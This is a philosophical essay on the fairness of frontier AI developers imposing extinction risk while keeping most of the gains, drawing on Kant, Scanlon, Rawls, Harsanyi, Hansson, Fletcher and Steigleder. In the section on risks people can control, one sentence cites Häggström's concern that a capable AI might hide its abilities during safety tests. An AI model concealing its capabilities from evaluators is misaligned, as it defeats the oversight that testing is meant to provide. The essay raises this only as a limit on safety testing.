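An unequal division of gains does not by itself show that developers merely use the people they endanger. In a raffle, one person takes the whole prize, but the organisers do not merely use the losers, who chose to buy tickets. And developers who endangered people without their consent would still have to justify doing so even if they divided the gains equally. The division matters because developers who lack consent may claim that the people exposed would share their purpose if they understood it. That claim is believable if the purpose is cures for everyone, even when it is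 made to someone who will not live to receive them. It is much less believable if the purpose is a higher share price and the people exposed own no shares. If the purpose is national dominance, the claim would be false for most of the people whom the developers' country would dominate.

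## Kant's example of the unequal war tax

A developer who cannot show that everyone exposed would accept the risk might argue instead that they could accept it, a weaker standard called possible consent. Kant applied this standard to public laws in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He thought, for example, that a whole people could never agree to a war tax that a ruler divides unfairly. Critics of the mismatch between who profits from frontier AI and who bears its risk might hope to use the same reasoning to condemn it.

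### The test and the tax

Kant thought laws should be ones that the united will of a whole people could have produced. He called this imagined agreement the original contract. He did not believe any people had ever made such a contract, and meant it as an idea for lawmakers to check their laws against.

A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, such as a law that makes one class of subjects hereditary rulers. If a people could possibly agree to a law, everyone has a duty to regard it as just, even if the people would probably refuse when asked.

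In a footnote, Kant considered a heavy, proportional war tax on all subjects. He held that subjects who think the war is unnecessary cannot call the tax unjust on that ground, because the war may be unavoidable and the tax indispensable. But a whole people, he argued, could never agree to a tax that oppressed some estate owners and spared others of the same class. They may protest such a tax, because "an unequal distribution of burdens can never be considered just".

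The example works only if the owners are of the same class. If the enemy had already burned the exempt owners' barns, the exemption might be fair, and a people could presumably agree to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains possible agreement by asking what people could rationally accept given any information they might learn. No information would make it rational for commoners to accept fewer privileges than a hereditary nobility. But people who oppose a war might approve of the war tax if they knew the ruler's reasons for fighting.

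### Equal risks and unequal gains

The unjust version of Kant's tax burdens people unequally. Frontier AI exposes everyone to the same extinction risk, and only the gains are unequal. A developer could therefore compare the risk to the proportionate tax, which Kant allowed.

That comparison ignores what people get back. Suppose ten owners have estates of equal size and the ruler needs 1,000 coins. He could charge all ten 100 each, which Kant would allow, or charge eight 125 each and spare the other two, which Kant would not. He could also charge all ten 125 and then refund the two he favours. Everyone would officially pay the same tax, but the result would be the same as under the unjust levy. If refunds didn't count, any ruler could get around the test this way. So net burdens must count, at least when the same law imposes the burden and provides the gain.

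A bootmaker who sells boots to the army may end the war richer than his neighbours, but his profit is not a refund of the tax and would not by itself make the tax unjust. The gains from frontier AI are partly like his, since the companies earn money by selling something customers want. But their gains come from the same activity that creates the danger, so the companies are more like a bootmaker who talks the ruler into the war. His neighbours would have a complaint about his profits that they wouldn't have about an ordinary bootmaker's.

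A Kantian could object that counting gains turns the test into a calculation of welfare. Kant insisted that no general principle of legislation can rest on happiness, because people disagree about what it is and change their minds. This is a good reason not to run his test on Bostrom's figures for life expectancy. But Kant could count levies without asking how unhappy they made anyone, and we can likewise count who bears the risk and who gains.

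Disasters short of extinction would also burden people unequally, because some are better protected than others. They are closer to the war tax that spares some owners, although no ruler has exempted anyone by law. The companies could reply that these differences in protection existed long before AI.

### Why Kant accepted great inequality

Kant did not object to unequal wealth as such. In the same essay, he wrote that people's equality as subjects is consistent with "the utmost inequality" in what they possess. By equality he meant that the same laws apply to everyone and that each person can use them against the others. A landowner may leave his estate to his children, and over generations this can create large differences between landowners and farm workers. So Kant would not have thought it unjust merely that a founder of Anthropic has $20 billion and a villager has almost nothing.

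In *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, Shell (2005) contrasts Kant with John Locke, who held that the poor must respect the property of the rich partly because they benefit from it too. Kant did not rely on any such benefit. On a strict Kantian view, Shell writes, the complaint of the poor that they gain nothing from unequal property "falls on deaf ears", though she adds that there are other Kantian arguments for redistribution.

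*Redistribution in the Kantian State* (Mikalsen, 2025) describes a dispute about those arguments. Some scholars think the distribution of goods does not matter in Kant's theory. Others, including Arthur Ripstein, start from Kant's view that freedom means not being subject to another person's choice. If some people own a great deal and others own nothing, the poor may survive only through the goodwill of the rich. These scholars conclude that a state that enforces property rights must also provide for the poor, and in 1797 Kant did defend taxing the wealthy for this purpose. Mikalsen argues that the same reasoning can support reducing inequality as well as relieving poverty.

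If Ripstein is right, how rich the owners of AI become matters less than whether other people end up living at their mercy. A worker would have a Kantian complaint if she lost her job to AI and had to rely on her former employer's charity, but not if she kept a secure living while the shareholders became extremely rich.

Kant also held that everyone must be able to reach any rank that talent, hard work and luck can earn, and that nobody may inherit a rank that holds others back, because being born is not something a person does. If the leading states used superintelligence to stop every other country from ever building it, most people would lose the chance to catch up because of where they were born. That would be more like a hereditary ruling class than like unequal wealth. But Kant was writing about subjects of the same state, so a critic would have to argue that the principle also applies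 between countries.

### How much a people could possibly agree to

The test is very easy to pass. Kant thought a law is acceptable, however painful, as long as there is no contradiction in supposing that a whole people could agree to it. So the surveys in which most Americans wanted proof of safety first would not count against a law allowing superhuman AI. Nor would it matter if the actual risk exceeded someone's break-even risk. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and only superintelligence could deflect it, everyone might agree to build it. If imagining such a situation is enough to pass the test, hardly any risk would fail.

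Christoph Horn's *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* (2025) criticises this looseness. Horn sees the test as a weakened form of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, adapted to actual states with imperfect rulers. He finds only four clear requirements: a law must leave people free to act, coordinate their freedom by a general rule, be enforceable, and have the form of a law. A rule that gave men privileges over women would meet all four. Horn also complains that Kant left out goods such as bodily integrity and health, so Kant's theory has trouble explaining why censorship is worse than a ban on Sunday shopping. The theory would presumably also have trouble distinguishing a risk of death from a tax.

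Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, reads the test more strictly. He thinks the people who imagine making the contract should set aside their personal preferences but keep their general knowledge of human nature. Kant denied women the vote, but Hill thinks second-class citizenship for women would surely fail the test if men and women both judged it from a genderless point of view. People could judge frontier AI similarly by setting aside whether they own shares in the companies that build it. They would still know that human beings want to live, and could reasonably ask why they should accept a risk to everyone for gains that go mainly to a few.

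Another of Kant's examples may be more useful to critics of AI than the tax. He thought a people had no right to fix its religious doctrines forever by law, because this would prevent its descendants from correcting mistakes. Extinction would leave no descendants, so perhaps a people has no right to risk it either. But Kant was discussing a law that was certain to bind later generations, whereas risking extinction may not cause it. The argument would also apply equally if everyone owned an equal share of the companies.

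Scholars also disagree about whether the test depends on agreement. *Natural Law and Public Reason in Kant's Political Philosophy* (2020) describes a division between commentators who think Kant based the legitimacy of laws on people's consent and those who read him as a natural law theorist. Krasnoff (2018), in *Más que consentimiento*, argues that the original contract is a requirement on how lawmakers and citizens should reason about laws, not an act of consent.

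The tax example gives some support to the view that fairness comes first, because Kant backed up his claim about what the people could accept by saying that unequal burdens are unjust. If fairness does come first, Dworkin's objection to hypothetical consent also applies to the tax, since the unfair division makes it wrong and the fact that nobody could agree to it is no further reason against it.

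### Whether the AI race is like an unavoidable war

Kant excused the proportionate tax because the war might be unavoidable. Some developers say the AI race is unavoidable too, because a rival would build superintelligence anyway. But Kant condemned a levy that spared some estate owners, even though it could pay for the same war. By the same reasoning, even if the race is unavoidable, a government would still have to divide the race's burdens fairly.

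It also matters who makes the claim. Kant did not allow subjects to judge whether a war was necessary. He thought a state needs a final authority, because nobody stands above both the ruler and the people to settle a disagreement between them. AI companies have no such authority. They may know things about their systems that the public doesn't, but they also help keep the race going and profit from it, so others have good reason to check their claim that nobody can stop racing.

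Kant was stricter about risking people's lives than about taxing them. Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives* reproduces a later passage in which he considered what right a state has to use its subjects' property and lives in a war, or to expose them to "hazard and danger". He concluded that citizens must actually consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. It is not enough that they could agree to it. A citizen whose representative voted against the war might still have to fight.

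Frontier AI is more like the war than the tax, because it endangers people's lives. The girl in Azerbaijan has no representatives in the countries where the leading companies work, so nobody there could give this consent on her behalf.

### Lawmakers, companies and people abroad

Kant's test is meant for lawmakers. Horn describes it as a thought experiment that a monarch carries out, and Krasnoff thinks it also applies to citizens who advise lawmakers. Most AI developers are private companies, so they might say the test doesn't apply to them.

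But being private makes their position worse. Kant held that one person cannot decide for another without injustice, so only the united will of the people can make laws. A nobleman who collected a war tax from his neighbours on his own authority would be a robber, even if he charged them all the same proportion. Likewise, a company could not justify the risk by exposing everyone equally. It needs a law that allows it to impose the risk, and lawmakers would then have to ask whether a people could agree to that law.

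People also do not owe companies the obedience that Kant thought they owe their ruler. He allowed subjects to criticise the ruler in writing but never to resist him by force. Subjects have equal legal rights against one another, however, and an AI company is a fellow subject. On Kant's view, a citizen who thinks a company is endangering her unlawfully may take it to court.

According to Horn, the test is also limited because it applies to the people of one state, not to all of humanity. Americans could possibly agree to a law that allows frontier AI, since much of the gain goes to their country and they can vote for their lawmakers. A law could therefore pass the test in the United States even though it exposed the girl, who is not American, to the risk of extinction and brought her nothing.

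Horn finds a broader version in Kant's *Towards Perpetual Peace*, where an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person could not announce the principle behind it without provoking everyone's resistance. AI companies do announce that their work is dangerous, and Anthropic warned investors about existential risks when it sold them shares. But Kant meant publicity only as a way to detect injustice, so openly admitting the danger does not show that a company may impose it.

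The tax example is therefore most useful against a government that spares some people a burden it imposes on others like them, even in an emergency. It could also apply if a government made everyone bear a risk but gave the gains to favoured companies, since this would work much like a tax refund. It doesn't show that a people could never agree to a risk with very unequal rewards. Kant gives critics of the companies better grounds for objecting that private firms are imposing the risk on their own authority, which would still apply even if everyone shared the gains equally.

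## Whether those exposed could reasonably reject the arrangement

An arrangement passes Kant's test if a whole people could possibly agree to it, so even a very bad bargain can pass. T. M. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection is harder to pass, because the girl in Azerbaijan could object even to a bargain that benefits her if someone could have offered her better terms without giving up much.

### One person's complaint against another's

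Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains two rules for when a rejection is reasonable. Under the individualist restriction, a person may object only on grounds of her own, such as her well-being or status, and nobody may add several people's complaints together. Under the greater burden principle, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle because of the burden it places on her if every alternative would place a much greater burden on someone else.

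Suppose killing a man called Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Each of them has a slight complaint against letting Bob live, but Bob has a far stronger complaint against being killed. Killing him is wrong, and it would still be wrong if it spared ten billion people the same discomfort.

For frontier AI, this means that a developer cannot add up the small benefits to a billion users and weigh the total against one person's risk of death, and a critic cannot add up eight billion deaths. The critic also cannot appeal to the value of humanity's future as such. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) points out that the theory excludes reasons that rest on the overall value of an outcome.

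Premise 4 seems to let a man who will die next week block the project. Under Scanlon's test he could not reasonably do so, because a catastrophe would take only a few days from him, while blocking the project might deprive other people of a cure.

### Judging a risk before or after someone is hurt

Scanlon's followers disagree about how strong a complaint people have when they are exposed to a risk. Endörfer illustrates the dispute with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by aeroplane debris. One day a falling part hits Jeb, and he loses his left arm.

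Ex ante contractualists judge the risk before anyone knows the outcome. Each person under the flight path then has only a one-in-a-million chance of injury, so their complaint is weaker than that of passengers who would have to give up flying. Ex post contractualists judge the risk by its expected outcome, which is that about ten people will be injured. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody will be injured is only about 1 in 22,000. Ex post contractualists therefore give the future victim's complaint its full weight, although nobody yet knows who the victim is. Without compensation, that complaint would be strong enough to rule out the flights. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford objected that this approach would make ordinary life extremely burdensome, much as a strict right against every risk would.

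Scanlon originally took the ex post side. In a passage quoted in an online forum discussion, *Risks and impositions*, he considered projects that seriously injure someone despite reasonable precautions. He weighed that person's complaint against the complaints of people who would lose out under a stricter rule. Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting Johann Frick, who defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

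In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safer one 8. Anyone who cared only about one child, whichever child it was, would choose the riskier vaccine. Frick concludes that this vaccine is the right choice, although about a thousand children will die.

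Rüger finds this reasoning seductive but rejects it, using the case of a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the person in the one weak box or injure the other 25, whose well-being would each fall from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her, because nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong as hers. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, killing one person gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, while injuring 25 gives each 9.52, so the ex ante view favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make that difference, and thinks contractualists should improve the ex post view instead.

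Frick's argument applies only to gambles that are good for each person taken separately, so it does not cover Jeb, who gets no benefit from air travel. Frick describes such cases as competitive from the start. Under the mismatch, frontier AI is like the vaccine if you are a shareholder who is sure to receive the new medicine, but like the flight path if you are a villager who is sure not to receive it.

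### When the harm is everyone's death

Falling debris hurts a few people while almost everyone else is better off, but extinction would leave nobody better off and give every person, including the developers, the greatest possible complaint. This widens the gap between the ex ante and ex post views. On the ex ante view, a 10% risk of death gives each person a complaint one-tenth as strong as a complaint against certain death. If an ex post contractualist gave the complaint its full weight, it would outweigh almost any benefit, even when the chance of extinction was one in a billion.

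Few ex post contractualists go that far. Endörfer gives the victim's complaint full weight only if it is close to certain that someone will suffer the harm, and allows others to discount it below that threshold. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a reason to discount it for AI catastrophes. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an AI disaster killing all 100 million people in a country. On average the research would save 50 lives, but the disaster would kill either everyone or no one. Arthur cannot tell the ten patients that he expects to save anyone by letting them die, so Curran gives each of the 100 million only a heavily discounted complaint, even ex post.

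On this reasoning, the two views agree about a 10% risk of extinction, because each person's complaint about dying again gets a tenth of its full weight. Oddly, an airline whose debris was expected to kill ten people would face an undiscounted complaint, but a project with a 10% chance of killing eight billion would not, although its expected death toll is 800 million. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the threshold. The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because a 10% chance of death is still 100,000 times the risk to each person under the flight path.

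Curran's conclusion concerns tiny reductions in risk for people in the distant future, so it gives developers little help. One of her examples even supports the objection. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road, and he would run a very small risk of being killed if he crossed. Most people think he must cross, but few would think so if the risk were one in ten. The girl's complaint about a 10% risk is therefore serious enough to count against other people's complaints of death.

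Some philosophers relax the ban on adding complaints together, so that many serious complaints can outweigh one that is somewhat more serious. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to a large number of people, contrary to the most popular ex ante and ex post views. If numbers count, it matters how many people gain. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI cures ageing for 1% of humanity if it succeeds, and that a death from ageing counts as much as a death from AI. A 10% extinction risk then amounts to 800 million expected deaths, against about 72 million that the cures would be expected to prevent. If the cures reached everyone, they would prevent 7.2 billion. But if a person's complaint is about the years of life she loses rather than about dying, the comparison favours the developers even at 1% access, because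 in Bostrom's model a cure adds far more years than an early death takes away.

Another proposal, from Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, is to count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. On that view, the girl would have a complaint even if no disaster happened. The complaint may not be strong, since she has never heard of the risk and so doesn't worry about it.

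Compensation can answer Jeb's complaint about losing his arm, but not a complaint about being killed. Endörfer compares paying $500,000 to each person the debris injures with paying 50 cents in advance to everyone under the flight path. Before the accident, the two schemes are worth the same to each person, so the ex ante view gives Jeb no reason to reject the 50 cents. After he has lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him he has already been paid. The same objection applies to workers who lose their livelihoods to AI, because someone could still pay them afterwards. If AI caused extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation would have to come in advance or as a share of the gains if things went well.

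### What a person with 10% access could reject

A hypothetical example shows how much a complaint depends on the alternatives. A woman has 40 years left to live and 10% access, and the benefit is 1,400 years, the figure from Bostrom's simplest model.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Her expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | | 40 |
| 10% extinction risk, concentrated gains | 0.9 × (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40) | about 158 |
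| 10% extinction risk, access for everyone | 0.9 × 1,400 | 1,260 |

Whether she can reasonably reject the arrangement depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the only alternative to concentrated gains is no frontier AI, she has a net gain of about 118 years and no complaint about her own prospects. If developers could have given everyone access at the same risk, she loses about 1,100 expected years because they chose not to.

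Endörfer describes a similar choice for air travel. Jeb's neighbours may have to accept flights without compensation for the injured if the alternative is no flights at all. But if airlines can afford to compensate the injured, the neighbours can reject any principle that lets the airlines refuse.

Developers might dispute whether everyone could have access. If there were only enough treatments for a tenth of humanity, the woman might be fairly entitled to no more than a place in a lottery, which would again give her about 158 years. Sharing might also discourage investors and delay the technology, but in this example only a very long delay would matter. With a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, she would still expect about 990 years if sharing put off the launch by a decade.

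The figures also depend on the size of the benefit. If success would extend her life to only 60 years, she would live an expected 37.8 years if the gains were concentrated and 54 if everyone had access. She could then object to concentrated gains even if the alternative were no frontier AI. Scanlon did not measure complaints in years of life, and a different measure could change how the complaints compare.

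So far, 10% access has meant that nobody knows whether the woman will receive the benefits. It could instead mean that a tenth of people, the owners, are certain to receive them and the rest, the villagers, are certain not to.

| Arrangement | Each owner | Each villager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% extinction risk, concentrated gains | 1,260 | 36 | about 158 |
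| 10% extinction risk, access for everyone | 1,260 | 1,260 | 1,260 |

The average is the same as before, but each villager now loses four expected years from the project. Each owner, however, would lose 1,220 expected years under a ban, so under the greater burden principle the owner's complaint against a ban looks much stronger than the villager's complaint against the project. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use Scanlon's test to stop frontier AI.

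One answer is that endangering someone needs a stronger justification than failing to extend someone else's life. Another is that a person can object to how others treat her as well as to the burdens this places on her. In Endörfer's example, a man points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, fires once, and fully compensates the stranger if he is hit. This is wrong even if the money makes up for the injury. The philosopher Rahul Kumar includes unfairness and threats to autonomy among the grounds for objecting to how one is treated. The villager could say that companies threaten her autonomy by gambling with her life without asking, though that complaint does not depend on how they divide the gains.

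Comparing concentrated gains with access for everyone avoids the difficulty. If the treatments were not scarce, each owner would still expect 1,260 years after sharing them, so sharing would cost him only money. If he refused, the villager would lose 1,224 expected years. Her complaint against that refusal is much stronger than her complaint against the project. It also holds on the ex post view, because success has a 90% chance in this example and, without sharing, would leave most of humanity certain to miss out. An ex post contractualist would discount the complaint very little.

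### The reply that a rival would build it anyway

A developer may accept all this but reply that there is no better alternative, because a rival would build the same system if the developer stopped. The baseline would then be the rival's frontier AI instead of a world without any. Suppose the rival would run a 20% risk of extinction and give the woman nothing. She would then expect only 32 years, and would have little reason to object to a more careful company building the system first.

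This reply is convincing only if the rival would go ahead whatever the company did and the company's own work does not make the rival hurry. Bostrom and colleagues describe how developers in a race may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for control methods to be installed and tested, and avoid methods that need a lot of computing power. A company that enters the race to make it safer could therefore make every other company less safe. Distrust of an earlier rival has already helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

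Scanlon's test applies to general principles, not to one company's decision. One such principle would let anyone endanger the whole world if somebody else would otherwise do it. Two developers could then each excuse themselves by pointing at the other, and the people exposed would have nobody to complain to. They could reasonably reject this principle in favour of one that requires developers to slow down if their rivals will do the same.

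Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies racing each other create a 10% risk. If one stopped alone, the risk would fall to 9%, and if both agreed to slow down, it would fall to 3%. The woman with 10% access would gain less than two expected years if one company stopped, but more than 12 if both slowed down. A company that cites only the smaller figure describes its own choice accurately but leaves out what it and its rival could do together.

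The strength of the complaint depends on how feasible the agreement is. Scher and colleagues drafted a possible treaty, but their draft doesn't show that governments would sign it or that inspectors could detect cheating. If honest companies slowed down while a reckless one carried on in secret, the people exposed could end up in more danger, and they might reasonably prefer that the race continue. That is a better excuse for a developer that has offered to slow down if others do than for one that has lobbied against any agreement.

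Bostrom and colleagues also mention another way out, in which one actor gains a lead large enough to stabilise the world if a catastrophe threatened. This could save the girl's life, but it would also put her at the mercy of that actor, so she would have good reason to insist on limits to its power first.

Even if a race is unavoidable, it excuses only the risk and not an unfair division of the profits. Kant similarly held that a war could justify a tax but not an unfair division of it. A company could promise in advance to share its profits without slowing its research, unless the promise drove away investors. If it did, the company would have to show that a smaller promise would also drive them away.

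### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls and Harsanyi would avoid the conflict between owners and villagers by imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which she will be. Their rules give different answers when applied to the table of owners and villagers.

| | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls: make the worst position as good as possible | access for everyone | no frontier AI | concentrated gains |
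| Harsanyi: make the average as high as possible | access for everyone | concentrated gains | no frontier AI |

Rawls's and Harsanyi's rules both prefer access for everyone. They disagree when nobody will share, because Rawls's chooser looks at the villager, who would fall from 40 years of life to 36, while Harsanyi's looks at the average, which would rise to about 158. Harsanyi's rule is about well-being rather than years of life, so extra years should count for less as lives get longer. On the curve Bostrom used for this, the average is equivalent to about 83 ordinary years, which is still more than the villager's original 40.

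Harsanyi's chooser has a one-in-ten chance of being an owner, so her expected years are the same as those of the woman with 10% access. A villager who is certain to miss out has no such chance. If a defender of concentrated gains told the villager that she would have accepted them behind the veil, she could answer that she would have accepted a chance at those gains, and that she never had one.

Rawls's rule is more protective of her, but applying it to AI is not straightforward. He proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, and compared positions by goods such as income and liberties. If we applied it to the worst possible outcome instead of the worst position, it would rule out any frontier AI development, because only development could end in extinction. And if everyone had access, concern for the worst off could favour taking the risk, as Bostrom argued, because the worst-off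 person in a world without AI may be someone who is dying now.

Bostrom and colleagues use a veil of ignorance that is partly real, because in 2018 nobody was sure when or where advanced AI would arrive, or who would build it. Most people also value an extra dollar less as they become richer. Both facts make it attractive to agree, as a kind of insurance, that whoever wins will share some of the gains with everyone else.

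Suppose success would give a tenth of people $1 million a year and the rest $10,000, and that doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to her welfare. Someone who did not know which group she would join would value this gamble as much as a guaranteed income of about $16,000 a year. Dividing the same money equally would give her $109,000. She should therefore accept sharing even if administering it wasted most of the money.

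Bostrom and colleagues make the same argument about power. They think most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. So people who do not know who will control superintelligence have a reason to agree in advance that everyone keeps some basic rights.

The argument appeals to self-interest, so it could persuade a shareholder who does not care about fairness. It covers only the unequal division after a success, since no insurance can pay out after extinction. It also works only while people are uncertain about who will win. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in 2018 that some places were less likely than others to build superintelligence, and a handful of companies in two countries are now far ahead. Nobody knows which of them will succeed, so they still have some reason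 to insure one another. They have much less reason to insure a villager in Azerbaijan, who would only ever receive payments.

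## How AI compares with other risks that benefit some and endanger others

People often bear risks from activities that profit others. Aircraft endanger people on the ground who never fly, and factories pollute the air of neighbours who own no shares in them. Most people think airlines and factories may operate anyway. If an objection to frontier AI based on this mismatch would also shut down airlines and factories, something in the objection must be wrong.

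Anyone who wants to keep the objection needs a rule that permits ordinary risks and explains why frontier AI is different. The rule can't require everyone's consent, since that would give every person a veto. Sven Ove Hansson, who helped devise the model of decision-makers, beneficiaries and people exposed to risk, has proposed a rule without that requirement.

### Hansson's rule

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed by other people to a risk of harm. To find out what could override it, he tries one rule after another and revises each where it fails.

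If any larger benefit, to anyone, could override the right not to be exposed to risk, a polluting factory in Sweden might be acceptable because Swedes as a whole gain more from it than they lose from the pollution. But the people next door bear the whole health risk and get only a small part of the money. If only a benefit to the person exposed could override the right, Hansson could object to strangers driving in Stockholm, since their trips are of no use to him, and they could object to his driving.

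Drivers can solve this by allowing one another to impose small risks. Hansson extends the idea to people who exchange different risks. You might live near one factory but use only the product of a distant one, while someone who lives near the distant factory uses only the product of yours. Neither of you gains from the factory next door, but you both gain from an arrangement that lets both factories run.

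He then imagines a society where one class lives in safety while another does the dangerous work, and where the workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside it. The arrangement benefits everyone, yet it seems unjust. So his final rule permits exposing a person to risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her.

The rule can allow air travel because a woman who never flies may still gain from a system that includes air ambulances and lets her put others at risk by driving past their houses. Under the rule, an unequal division of gains also matters in itself. Even if a small chance of a much longer life makes the risk worth taking for a villager, she could complain that her share of the gains is unfair.

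The rule also changes what a developer has to prove. Under standard risk analysis, the developer must show that the total benefits exceed the total risks. Hansson instead requires sufficient reasons to expose a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith. Even good reasons override her right not to be exposed without cancelling it, so the developer may still have duties towards her afterwards.

### Risks people impose on one another

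In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher asked when people who cause accidents should have to pay for them, and distinguished reciprocal risks from one-sided ones. Two aircraft flying near each other create a reciprocal risk, since each endangers the other about equally. An aircraft creates a one-sided risk for the house beneath it, because the homeowner poses no danger to the pilot.

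Fletcher thought that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. On this view, neighbours must put up with the ordinary risks of one another's pets, but someone who keeps a wild animal must pay for the damage it does. Fletcher (1986) later wrote that this view rests on Kantian principles, whereas the rival approach of weighing costs against benefits is utilitarian.

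He did not think the law should forbid every one-sided risk. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and he treated compensation as a substitute for the equal security they lose. Compensation works well when the harm is a damaged roof, but it does not work for extinction.

Under Fletcher's distinction, OpenAI and Anthropic are like two aircraft in the same airspace, and the girl in Azerbaijan is on the ground. But whether a risk is reciprocal does not determine how much danger is acceptable. In an English case he discusses, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in a district full of reservoirs, where neighbours all imposed the same risk on one another. By that reasoning, Azerbaijan could make the AI risk more reciprocal by starting its own reckless project,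 but this would put the girl in more danger.

Fletcher also separates justifying an act from excusing it. In one American case, a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, and the cab then endangered a crowd of pedestrians. The court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay at the wheel, but it did not give taxi drivers a general right to abandon moving cabs. A developer who says that rivals force him to race may be asking for a similar excuse. Even if he deserves one, the people exposed to the risk still have a complaint against him. His case for an excuse is also weaker than the driver's, because he chose to enter the race and has had years to think about it.

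### Risks that people can control

The philosopher Klaus Steigleder doubts that reciprocity explains why driving is permissible. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), he points out that pedestrians and cyclists without cars do not impose the same risk on drivers. If we count all the different risks that people impose on one another, as Hansson does, it is hard to tell whether the exchange is even.

Steigleder's own explanation balances people's right not to be exposed by others to serious risks without sufficient reason against their right, within limits, to do things that create risks for others. A careful driver can be certain enough that he won't kill anyone, so a ban on driving would restrict him too much. Serious risks that the person acting cannot control are generally forbidden. So are risks that could harm a great many people at once, even if they seem controllable.

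He allows exceptions if the people exposed give informed and voluntary consent, or if the risk protects more important rights in an emergency. A risky practice can also be acceptable if it is the only way to avoid greater risks, provided that each person exposed is better protected overall and the community helps those who are harmed.

One of Steigleder's emergencies is a parent rushing a badly injured child to hospital, which resembles Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early to save people who are dying now. Steigleder is inclined to think that the parent may break the speed limit only as far as he can still control the added danger to others. A developer in a hurry to cure diseases would likewise have to show that he still has control. Häggström doubts that current safety tests could show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable system might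 hide its abilities during them.

### Driving, aircraft, a nuclear plant and frontier AI

The three accounts can be applied to four cases. The third, a nuclear power station near a border, is hypothetical.

| | Size of the risk | Is it reciprocal? | Advantage to the people exposed | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | small if drivers take care | among drivers, but not for pedestrians without cars | deliveries, ambulances and permission to drive | possible for injuries and for bereaved families |
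| Aircraft over houses | one in a million over a lifetime, in Endörfer's example | no | travel and trade for most, little for Jeb | as for driving |
| Nuclear station near a border | small chance of an accident that could harm many | only if both countries have such stations | perhaps none across the border | possible if the operator or its government will pay |
| Frontier AI | about 3% this century, on one estimate of extinction | among developers only | uncertain, perhaps none | impossible after extinction |

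Driving meets nearly every criterion. The risk from aircraft is less reciprocal, but it is tiny for each household, and someone can pay for the damage.

The nuclear station is closer to frontier AI. The villagers across the border get no electricity or tax revenue from it, and they cannot vote for the government that licensed it. Steigleder would generally forbid such a risk unless nuclear power were the only way to avoid a greater one. Under Hansson's rule, the operator might make the station acceptable by selling the villagers cheap electricity and guaranteeing payment after an accident. The two countries could also agree to tolerate stations on each other's borders, much as the neighbours of the two factories do. Crossing a border therefore does not in itself make the risk wrong, but it makes fair terms harder to arrange.

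Frontier AI compares badly on all four counts. A 3% risk is 30,000 times the risk Jeb runs, and the girl gains no new permissions in return for bearing it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers the defence that best fits Steigleder's account. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept an extinction risk from AI of up to 2%, because other dangers also threaten to wipe out humanity and AI might save us from them. If he is right, AI could protect the girl's life as well as any shareholder's, even if she never received its medicines. But this defence works only if the other dangers are greater than the danger from AI and there is no safer way to reduce them. Häggström thinks the present risk from AI is far above 2%, and that it is up to developers to show otherwise. He adds that the risk would soon add up if each new system were allowed 2%. With 35 such systems, humanity would have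 slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

### The Trinity test

Häggström knows of one striking precedent for risking everyone's life, the Trinity test of July 1945, in which the United States exploded the first atomic bomb. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had suggested that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enormous energy. If the reaction had spread through the atmosphere, it would have ended life on Earth.

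Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later said that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running that risk, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, cited in Nautilus, Compton wanted to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe rejected the idea of ignition, saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". According to Inside Science, he denied that the probability had ever been three in a million, because ignition was impossible.

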